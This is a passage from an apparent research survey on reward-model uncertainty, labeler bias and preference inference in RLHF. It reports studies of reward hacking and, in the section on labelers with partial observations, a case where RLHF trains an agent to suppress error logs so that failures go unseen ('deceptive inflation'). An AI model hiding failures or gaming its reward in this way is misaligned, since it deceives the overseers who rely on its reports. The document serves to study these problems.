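Penalties help with the errors they are meant for. Hahami and colleagues recount that Coste and colleagues compared using an ensemble's mean score, its lowest score and a penalty on variance, and found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. The separate errors of individual models can be large. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

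Banerjee and Gopalan propose a training rule that moves the language model less toward answers with uncertain rewards. They prove that, under their assumptions, this rule is no more likely than the ordinary one to leave the model worse than it started. In a simulation with 1,000 rewards of very unequal uncertainty, the new rule cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 and left the average almost unchanged. When the rewards were about equally uncertain, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12, so the benefit comes mainly from knowing which rewards are more uncertain.

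The paper's proof assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus noise with mean zero. The familiar overrated answer in the table above violates that assumption. The paper's example also has three options, but its overrated option is the uncertain one, and the scores of the other two are reliable.

An uncertainty penalty can offer little gain over a plain average of the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean with more cautious rules, such as subtracting one standard deviation from it, and found little difference. The mean was usually best or nearly best, though the cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on Reddit summaries. The penalty is also noisy when the ensemble is small. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimate from five models has a typical relative error of about 71%.

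An uncertainty penalty can also reject good answers. If the novel answer in the table had a true value of 3, the penalty would have rejected the best of the three. A strong penalty also keeps a system close to the kinds of answers that raters have already seen, where the models have had the most data from which to learn the bias in the labels.

### Asking people about uncertain cases

Developers also use uncertainty to choose which examples to label, which is called active learning. They hope the model will learn more from labels for uncertain cases than from labels for random ones. Christiano and colleagues chose video clips this way in 2017, with mixed results.

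Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ways of using an ensemble to choose training data. Each method chose 4,096 of about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. One chose the comparisons whose outcome the ensemble predicted with the least confidence, and another chose those on which its members disagreed most. A third picked a member at random and followed its scores. None did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

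To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the exact probability of every label and could measure each prediction's error. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and this error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Although the ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated to human choices, its disagreement did not reliably identify which predictions were bad.

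Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues fit that explanation. The errors in Gleave and Irving's test were also errors in predicting the labels, the kind that disagreement between members has the best chance of detecting.

Newer evidence is inconclusive. Afrin and Shihab trained one language model on the prompts that divided a panel of judges most and another on prompts chosen at random. Across three pairs of runs, choosing by disagreement raised the score from a separate judge by an average of 0.023 compared with random choice, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The training labels came from the panel's average score, so they included any error the judges shared.

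Better uncertainty estimates would not fix label bias. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries, and the resulting model copied the first sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to labelers who were short of time and used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The members of an ensemble trained on those labels would probably agree that copied summaries are good, so their disagreement would seldom flag these summaries for more labeling. If it did, the same hurried labelers would approve the copies again.

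### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A second judge helps more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Large language models that reason before answering are often better judges than reward models, but they are too slow to check every comparison. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends only the uncertain ones to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

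They tested this on two collections of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. On RewardBench, the reward model was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. On RM-Bench, the figures were 68.0% and 88.1%. For the same number of calls to the judge, sending it the uncertain pairs gave higher accuracy than sending it random pairs. A language model trained with this mixture of verdicts also improved, but by at most about one percentage point on a standard test.

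So uncertainty did identify pairs on which a second opinion was useful. But its correlation with accuracy was only −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench, so many confident verdicts were still wrong. Xu and colleagues keep the reward model's score for every pair below the uncertainty threshold. They estimate uncertainty with a form of Gaussian process, which gives low uncertainty to answers similar to those in the training data, so familiar answers that raters habitually overrate would rarely reach the judge.

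The method also treats the judge's verdict as almost certainly correct, which is reasonable if the judge is much more accurate than the reward model and makes different mistakes. Kohli's results are a reason to check this, since language models from different companies had strongly correlated errors on RewardBench too.

Sending the pairs a reward model is uncertain about to a reliable judge can reduce average error and still miss every error caused by label bias. Suppose a reward model compares 10,000 pairs of answers. It is uncertain about 1,000 unfamiliar pairs and gets 300 of them wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 900 of those wrong because of a bias in its labels. If the judge can check 1,000 pairs and receives the uncertain ones, it can correct the 300 errors but none of the 900.

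| Pairs sent to the judge | Mistakes corrected | Confident mistakes corrected | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 1,000 at random | about 120 | about 90 | 10.8% |
| The 1,000 uncertain pairs | 300 | 0 | 9% |

Sending the uncertain pairs corrects more than twice as many mistakes as sending random ones, so a developer comparing total accuracy would rightly prefer it. But all 900 confident mistakes remain undetected, because the judge never sees a confident pair. If the developer sent 900 uncertain pairs and 100 randomly chosen confident ones, the judge would correct about 270 mistakes among the uncertain pairs and about 10 among the confident ones. The total would be slightly lower, but those 10 corrections would be the first evidence that about a tenth of the confident verdicts are wrong.

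## How can a system treat labels as evidence about the objective?

A model can represent uncertainty about label bias only if it includes the bias as an unknown, and an ordinary reward model doesn't. The alternative is to treat the true value v as the unknown and each label as evidence about it.

This requires a *labeler model*, an assumption about how labels arise from the true objective, including the labeler's mistakes. For every possible true value v and bias b, it gives the probability of each label. If v and b are independent beforehand, updating gives

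P(v, b | labels) ∝ P(labels | v, b) × P(v) × P(b)

Adding up the probabilities over all values of b gives a posterior for v alone. An ordinary reward model is the special case where P(b) assigns all probability to b = 0.

### A prior on the bias

Suppose an answer's true value v has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the bias b for that answer has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.25. An unlimited number of raters then score the answer, and their scores average 1. A model that ignores bias implies that v is exactly 1, while a model with the prior on b implies only that v + b = 1.

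Many pairs of v and b add up to 1, and the priors determine how plausible each pair is. The prior variance of v is four times that of b, so the model attributes four fifths of the average to v and one fifth to b. The posterior mean of v is therefore 0.8, and its variance is

(1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2

That is a standard deviation of 0.45, so a 95% interval for v runs from −0.08 to 1.68. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation for v falls from 0.75 after one score to 0.49 after 16 and 0.45 after 100. Further scores barely reduce it, because they only help determine the sum v + b.

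The result depends heavily on the prior for b. The table shows what the same unlimited scores, averaging 1, imply under different priors.

| Standard deviation of the prior for b | Posterior mean of v | Posterior standard deviation of v | Probability that v is above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bias ignored) | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 76% |
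| 2 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 59% |

Scores for many answers would help a little, because the system could use them to estimate how much the averages vary from one answer to the next. In the main example, that variance should be 1.25. But true values with a variance of 0.75 and biases with a variance of 0.5 would also give 1.25, so the system could not tell from the scores how much of the variance comes from each.

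A prior for rater bias centered on zero makes the model less confident, but it contains no information about which way raters err. In the ten-point example, with unlimited ratings, the hedged correct answer scores 1 point below the flat wrong one. Suppose the priors for the true gap and for the bias in the gap both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 respectively. The wrong answer then has a 56% chance of being better, whereas a model that ignored bias would be certain that it was. If an analyst has reason to think that raters mark hedged answers down by about 3 points, give or take 2, the correct answer has an 80% chance of being better.

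This kind of uncertainty can also apply to familiar answers, which ensembles tend to miss. In the earlier example, no uncertainty penalty could make a system prefer a good answer with a mean score of 1.6 to an overrated one with a mean score of 2.0. Suppose the analyst distrusts the overrated answer's style and gives its bias a variance of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the other answer. If both true values have the prior used above, the posterior means are 1.33 for the overrated answer and 1.45 for the good one, so the good answer ranks first, but only because the analyst knew which style to distrust.

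### What unlimited labels leave open

Statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* when unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single one. Economists and epidemiologists often face this problem and have worked out how a posterior behaves in such cases.

The usual approach separates what the data can determine (the identified part) from what they cannot. In the example, the data determine the sum v + b but not v and b separately. *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* states as a general theorem that data update beliefs about the identified part, but once that part is known, beliefs about the rest stay as they were in the prior. Two analysts who agree about the identified part could therefore still disagree about whether raters are biased, however much data they collect.

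Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, traces this line of work to a 1998 paper by Poirier. Poirier's paper includes the example above, in different notation, as the case of a mean measured with an unknown average error. Jiang proves a more general result, in which the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the values that the data allow.

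Suppose, for example, that raters judge answers on a continuous scale but record only the whole number, so that a judgment of 7.6 becomes a 7. If the recorded scores average 6.3, the average judgment lies somewhere between 6.3 and 7.3. With a flat prior, the posterior is flat over that range, and its standard deviation stays at 0.29 however many scores the raters record. A 95% interval covers only the middle 95% of the range, even though the values at the ends fit the scores equally well. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, use a large-sample approximation to analyze how such intervals differ from frequentist confidence sets.

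Preferring simple models can do harm here. A model that includes label bias and one that omits it both fit the labels, so standard model selection would favor the one that omits it, because it has fewer unknowns. Jiang and Li (2015), in *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, warn against this with an example in which the data show only that a mean lies between −0.1 and 0.3. A model that fixes the mean at 0 fits perfectly and is the simplest available, but the true mean is 0.1. They recommend averaging over all the models that fit, since picking one may exclude the truth.

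An analyst who doesn't trust any single prior can report the results of many. If the standard deviation of b could be anything from 0.1 to 1, the analyst would report posterior means of v from 0.99 to 0.50, as in the table. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a more cautious method by Giacomini and Kitagawa, which uses one prior for the part that the data determine and every possible prior for the rest. If the analyst assumed only that b lies within 0.5 of zero, v could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The analyst can also estimate the set of allowed values itself. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a posterior for that set converges to the correct set as data accumulate.

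### A worked case from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long worked with data that contain systematic errors. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* (Gustafson and McCandless, 2010) reanalyzed a study from the late 1970s that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. The study compared 367 cancer patients with 643 other hospital patients. The odds ratio was 2.75, where 1 would mean no association, and the 95% interval was 1.66 to 4.55. This interval allows for random variation but assumes that everyone reported their coffee drinking correctly.

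Gustafson and McCandless added two unknowns: the probability that a coffee drinker reports drinking coffee, and the probability that a non-drinker reports not drinking it. They gave each a prior with a mean of 90% and a 5% chance of being below 75%. The interval for the odds ratio became 1.99 to 75.1, almost four times as wide on the logarithmic scale that statisticians usually use to compare such intervals. Its lower end rose because random misreporting weakens an association, so correcting for it strengthens the association.

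Most people in both groups said they drank coffee, which would be unlikely if many coffee drinkers denied it. The posterior for drinkers' accuracy was therefore much narrower than the prior, while the posterior for non-drinkers' accuracy was almost the same as the prior. So labels can rule out some kinds of mistake, but often not the most important kind.

Gustafson and McCandless also tried a prior for a different bias. The comparison patients may have been drinking less coffee because they were ill, which would make coffee look more dangerous. Allowing for this lowered the odds ratio to 2.12 and widened the interval by only 7.7% on the logarithmic scale, so the association still looked solid. But later researchers failed to reproduce it. The original result may have been due to chance or to several biases acting together. A prior on one bias adds no uncertainty about the others, and an analyst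 can easily overlook an important one.

These methods are still uncommon, even in medicine. Oganisian (2026), in *Stress-Testing Assumptions*, attributes this mainly to a lack of accessible guidance and provides worked examples with code. In each example, an assumption that the data can't test becomes another unknown with its own prior.

### Treating a designer's reward as evidence

Earlier work had inferred people's goals from their behavior. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at Berkeley proposed treating a reward that an engineer writes by hand as evidence about what the engineer wanted.

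In their example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favors short routes and penalizes grass. She doesn't think of lava. When the robot later encounters lava, her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environments she has in mind. Let w be the true reward, expressed as a list of weights on features such as steps on grass, and let w̃ be the reward she writes. Their labeler model is

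P(w̃ | w) ∝ e^(β × w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters, on average, when it follows w̃ in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is the true value of that behavior. The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior for the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The constant Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a possible true reward w gains support when w̃ would have led to behavior that scores higher under w than the behavior the alternatives would have produced.

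Suppose Alice could write only two rewards, one that penalizes grass and one that ignores terrain, and that β = 1. If she dislikes grass, the resulting routes are worth −2 and −5 to her, so she writes the first reward with probability 95%. If she doesn't mind grass, the first reward causes a pointless detour and the routes are worth −3 and −2, so she writes it with probability 27%. Observing the first reward therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by about 3.5.

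The weight on lava doesn't affect these numbers, because no route in the training environment crosses lava. A true reward that heavily penalizes lava explains Alice's choice just as well as one that ignores lava, so the posterior for that weight equals the prior. The robot can therefore recognize that her reward provides no information about lava.

Computing Z(w) is hard because it requires planning a route for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation replaces the written reward with imaginary demonstrations of the behavior it produces. The number of demonstrations is β, so a robot that trusts its designer more acts as if it had seen more evidence.

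### Planning for the worst case

A robot that maximizes expected reward over the posterior plans as if the average weights were correct, so its uncertainty does not make it cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route with the highest value under the worst weights in the sample.

Suppose each step subtracts 1 point. A direct route takes 4 steps, one of them across lava, and a detour takes 8 steps on dirt. The posterior sample contains three possible weights for lava.

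| Weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −6 | −10 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −8 |
| Worst case | −10 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average crosses the lava, while one that maximizes the worst case takes the detour.

The worst case also depends on where zero is set. If one action's features define the zero point, that action scores 0 under every set of weights, and a cautious robot will choose it unless an alternative scores higher under every set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features from training as the zero point, which favors routes like those the designer had in mind. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it over the whole route, where a single sampled set of weights has to contain the worst value for every type of terrain.

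The tests used simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot could detect lava, but its designer had given lava no meaningful weight in the reward. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for all the terrain in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. Taking the written reward literally often led the robot onto lava, while inferring the true reward and planning for the worst case mostly kept it off.

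In two harder versions, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each cell and no lava detector. The method still worked well when the reward depended directly on these measurements. Both the literal robot and the cautious one did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the behavior it learned from was planned on the classifier's output, which is not a weighted sum of the raw measurements. It had to find weights that matched this behavior and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

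Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They also assume that the designer's errors are independent and leave systematic errors for later work. This is a major gap for label bias. The method represents uncertainty about situations that the training environment does not cover, but raters who punish hedging do so throughout the training data, where the method treats the evidence as most reliable.

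Later work lets the robot ask questions. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes an earlier method by Mindermann and colleagues that asks a designer which of several rewards works best in a training environment. The method selects the questions whose answers should give the most information about the true reward. Liampas's robot asks such questions about groups of new environments as it encounters them, so that it can learn about features absent from training, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In his simulations, this was more accurate than the earlier methods. His approach relies on a designer who can tell which behavior is better.

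### Labelers who see only part of what happened

People who train AI agents often can't tell which behavior is better because they see only part of it. An agent may run hundreds of commands but show its user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a labeler in this situation, whose bias comes from their beliefs about what the log leaves out.

Let G(s) be the true value, or *return*, of a sequence of events s. The labeler sees only observations o(s) and forms beliefs B(s′ | o), the probability that each possible sequence s′ produced them. She compares logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the value she expects given her beliefs. The *observed return* of a sequence is this expected value:

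G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

If each sequence always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. It then predicts every choice probability correctly and has no epistemic uncertainty left. The label bias, G_obs(s) − G(s), is how much the labeler overrates what happened.

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The agent can stop after installing the driver, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. Stopping is worth 1 point, a successful installation 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. If the log shows the driver installation but has no message about CUDA, the labeler can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

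Suppose that installation succeeds half the time and that the labeler considers the two explanations equally likely. She then values the ambiguous log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. The agent's options have these expected values:

| After installing the driver | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

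Standard RLHF trains the agent to hide errors whenever the labeler's suspicion is below 5/6, because an ambiguous log then looks better to the labeler than a visible failure. In simulations, the agent's behavior switched at exactly that threshold.

A more suspicious labeler does not always help. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so stopping is best, but the labeler is 90% sure that an ambiguous log hides a failure. Stopping then has an observed return of −4.4, while a normal installation has −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would leave a log that the labeler suspects of hiding a failure.

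Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better to the labeler than it would under the best behavior, and she overestimates it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which the agent accepts a worse result so that the labeler underestimates it less. They prove that, when observations are deterministic, if RLHF selects a behavior that isn't truly optimal and rejects one that is, the selected behavior must show at least one of these failures relative to the rejected one.

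### What knowing the labeler's beliefs can settle

Suppose now that the system knows B exactly. It can then look for returns G that would have produced the observed choices, given what the labeler believed. Lang and colleagues prove that another return G̃ fits the choices equally well if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + a constant

where G′ satisfies two conditions. It must be a return that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce, and its expected value under the labeler's beliefs must be zero for every possible log. They call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

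This problem is narrower than the earlier identifiability problem, in which any function h could be shifted from the bias to the true value. Knowing B rules out every h that would change the labeler's expected value for at least one log.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the labeler's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the labeler considers them equally likely, values of 11 and 11 fit the choices as well as 1 for normal logging and 21 for suppressed errors. The second pair would give an agent a strong incentive to suppress errors.

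In a second example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation produces the same log as stopping after Python. A verbose option also reports success, but the labeler dislikes the long output. Here the ambiguity disappears because the choices between other logs determine the values of the individual states.

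Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that knew the labeler's beliefs in two settings of each example.

| Package | Chance of success | Labeler's belief about an ambiguous log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Installs, hides errors | Installs, hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Installs, normal logging | Stops (optimal) |
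| NumPy | 50% | 90% that installation succeeded | Stops | Installs, normal logging (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that installation succeeded | Installs, verbose logging | Installs, normal logging (optimal) |

Knowing the beliefs led to the best behavior in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the first, where the agent still hid errors, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the remaining ambiguity. The second setting has the same kind of ambiguity, so they consider the agent's success there lucky. The two NumPy results match the theory's predictions.

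These experiments used a simulated labeler, and the reward models learned from her exact choice probabilities. The results therefore test the mathematics and provide no evidence about how well anyone could model a real labeler. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the choices lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF does.

A system could act cautiously whenever several returns fit the labels, as the robot did with lava. It would still need a prior, because the worst case for either way of installing CUDA is unboundedly bad if there is no limit on how far the values of the two kinds of success can differ.

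### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

No one knows a labeler's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors are tolerable if there is no ambiguity. If the assumed beliefs differ from the real ones by at most a sufficiently small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most

ρ × (size of G) × Q

where Q depends on the labeler's real beliefs. Halving ρ halves this limit, but Q can be large if the labeler's beliefs barely distinguish between different events.

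Suppose a good outcome is worth 10 points more than a bad one, and the labeler sees one of two logs. One log makes her 60% sure of the good outcome and the other makes her 40% sure, so her valuations of the logs differ by 2 points. If the system assumes 55% and 45%, it divides 2 by 0.10 and infers that the outcomes differ by 20 points, twice the true difference. The same error of five percentage points matters less when the logs are more informative. If they make her 90% and 10% sure, her valuations differ by 8 points, and a system that assumes 85% and 15% infers a difference of 11.4 points, which is 14% too high.

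The theorem doesn't cover large errors or cases where some ambiguity remains, and a badly wrong model of the labeler can mislead a system no matter how much data it has.

### From whole histories to features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events that might have produced a log. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* by Lang and Forré (2025), assumes instead that a labeler judges behavior by a limited set of features and may be wrong about which features are present. The true value is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the labeler's rating applies the same weights to the features she believes she saw.

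Take the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Suppose a labeler cares about whether the hand grasps the object and how many seconds it takes. She rates a one-second clip of an idle hand −1, so each second subtracts 1 point. She rates a two-second clip 8 because she believes it shows a grasp, when the hand is only hovering in front of the object. If the system has information about her mistaken belief, it can infer that a real grasp adds 10 points and that the hovering clip's true value is −2. Standard training would assign the hovering clip a value of 8.

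Some feedback would not determine the weights. If every clip looked like a two-second grasp, the system would learn only that a grasp and two seconds together are worth 8. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behavior are weighted sums of the features that labelers believe they see. The labelers' beliefs must vary enough to separate the features, but they don't need to be right about any particular clip.

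Nobody has a list of the features a real labeler uses, so Lang and Forré relax this requirement too. A substitute model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the true one can. If it also leaves no ambiguity, it gives the correct values even though its features differ from the labeler's. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain most of the concepts people use. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the labeler's, but it has more weights to determine from the same feedback. The proposal is theoretical, and they did not test it on real feedback.

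They also point out that a belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the true objective. A model with "goodness" as its only feature would always fit, but specifying how much goodness each behavior has would require already knowing the true objective.

Missing observations are only one source of mistaken beliefs. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the same problem arises whenever labelers are seriously uncertain, including about the future. For example, someone may read all of an AI system's advice and still rate it too highly because its consequences haven't appeared yet. A model of this labeler would need to include what she expected to happen as well as what she thought she saw.

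## What happens if the model of the labeler is wrong?

If a system's model of this labeler leaves out what she expected, the system will treat her high rating as evidence that the advice was good, and more ratings of the same kind will make it more certain of this. A posterior over objectives can therefore also become confident and wrong if the labeler model leaves out the mistakes people make.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a nearby prize worth 1 point to her and a distant prize that she must give up 1 point to reach. A robot watches her to find out whether the distant prize is worth 4 points to her or only 1, and at first considers both values equally likely. It assumes she is *noisily rational*, meaning that she weighs both options correctly and picks the better one more often, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. In fact, the distant prize is worth 4 points to her, but she never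 plans far enough ahead to consider it, so she takes the nearby prize every time.

Under the robot's assumption, she would take the nearby prize 12% of the time if the distant one were worth 4 points, and 73% of the time if it were worth 1. Each time she takes the nearby prize, the robot therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong value by about 6, and after five such choices the odds exceed 8,000 to 1. A robot that knew she was short-sighted would stay at even odds, as would a robot that ignored her choices.

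Letting the robot estimate how noisy her choices are would not solve this. Her choices are perfectly consistent, so she looks like a careful person who sees little value in the distant prize. To believe the prize is worth 4 points, the robot would have to assume she chooses at random, and even then each of her choices would have a probability of only 50%.

### Getting the type of mistake right

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this effect in simulations. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check an inference about it. For each simulated person, they altered one part of the standard calculation of an optimal plan. One person looked only a few steps ahead, for example, and another overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A system then used each person's actions in small random environments to calculate a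 posterior over 64 possible rewards.

Treating a biased person as noisily rational gave much worse results than using the correct model of the bias. In some cases, the system would have done better to ignore the person's behavior and keep its prior.

The model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Some people in the simulations stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, while others gave too little weight to later rewards. A system that mistook either form of short-sightedness for the other also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

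A bias that the system models correctly can even make behavior more informative about the reward. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all of them, so the system's average log-loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 it would get by guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the loss fell to 0.690. But the system can use this information safely only if it models the driver as short-sighted.

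### When small errors stay small

No model of people will be exact, so it matters how quickly errors in the model turn into errors in the inferred objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both a reassuring result and a discouraging one. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model assumes. The reassuring result is

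expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

It requires the logarithm of every action's probability, as a function of the unknown reward, to curve downward by at least c everywhere. Each action is then most probable under one value of the reward, and less probable the further the reward is from that value in either direction.

The scores in the earlier example, with true value v, bias b and standard deviation s, satisfy the condition with c = 1/s². A model that ignores the bias has a KL divergence of b²/(2s²), so the limit is exactly b². A better model of the raters could reduce this part of the error, but more scores could not.

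The condition fails when an action makes sense for low and high values of the unknown reward but not for those in between. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6. An observer who sees a person move up can't tell which range the parameter is in, and a small error in the model of that person could shift the estimate from one range to the other.

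The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She values low numbers but is intensely fixated on a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is so narrow that the fixation hardly changes her overall choice probabilities. But if the system's only observation is that she picked 1, it will conclude that she values high numbers.

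Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. Their experiments support this. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and had a system infer the pad's location from the imitator's behavior. As they moved the system's model of the player from a near-optimal pilot toward the imitator, the error in the inferred location fell steadily. However, the system had to infer only a single number, and inferring a real objective can go wrong in far more ways.

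Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the bound when its condition failed could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it. The bound is also hard to use in practice, because it compares the person's behavior with what the model predicts *at the true reward*, which is unknown. The robot that watched the short-sighted person could learn to predict her choices almost perfectly and still be wrong about the distant prize.

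### Preferences or mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of a person's behavior is not enough to determine what she wants. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behavior and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any reward, some planner would produce the same behavior.

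Take a rater who always chooses flat wrong answers over hedged correct ones. At least four descriptions fit everything she does.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | She mistakes confidence for correctness |
| Whatever she in fact chooses | Perfectly rationally |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit |
| Incorrect answers | She pursues the opposite of what she wants, and mistakes confidence for correctness |

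Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve the ambiguity here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program. Any description that fits the person generates her behavior when its planner is applied to its reward, so a program for the behavior alone is at most slightly longer than the simplest description. A few more instructions turn that program into the second description, by awarding a point for whatever she would do, or into the third. Both are therefore close to the simplest description possible. The fourth reverses the signs of the reward and planner in the first, so it is about as simple as the first.

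The first description probably needs much more information. For instance, it has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable description. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any description short.

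A system that acts on someone's preferences would do opposite things under the first and fourth descriptions, even though both predict the same behavior. This kind of ambiguity would be harmless in physics. Armstrong notes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either one.

Examining a person's reasoning might help reveal what they want. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a poker hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be inferring from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to stay in. An observer who could see whether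 she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which reward she had, provided the observer knew what each step in her reasoning meant.

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. Another is that a correction someone makes after checking the facts is better evidence of what she wants than her first, hurried choice. This second assumption would rule out the second description if the rater changed her mind on learning that the flat answer was wrong. The correction alone would not rule it out, because it would also fit a person whose wishes had changed.

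### Does uncertainty defeat Goodhart's law?

A system that doesn't know the exact objective could consider many candidate objectives and choose the plan with the highest average score across them. A plan that exploited a flaw in one candidate might score badly under the others. Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) that this can work if the candidates include everything the designers know.

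In his example, people might care about 1,005 features of the world. They certainly care about 5 of them and also about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a feature raises its level from 0 to √x. Some of the uncertain features are expensive and cost 40 times as much to raise to the same level. If there are 40 expensive features, the agent chooses these levels:

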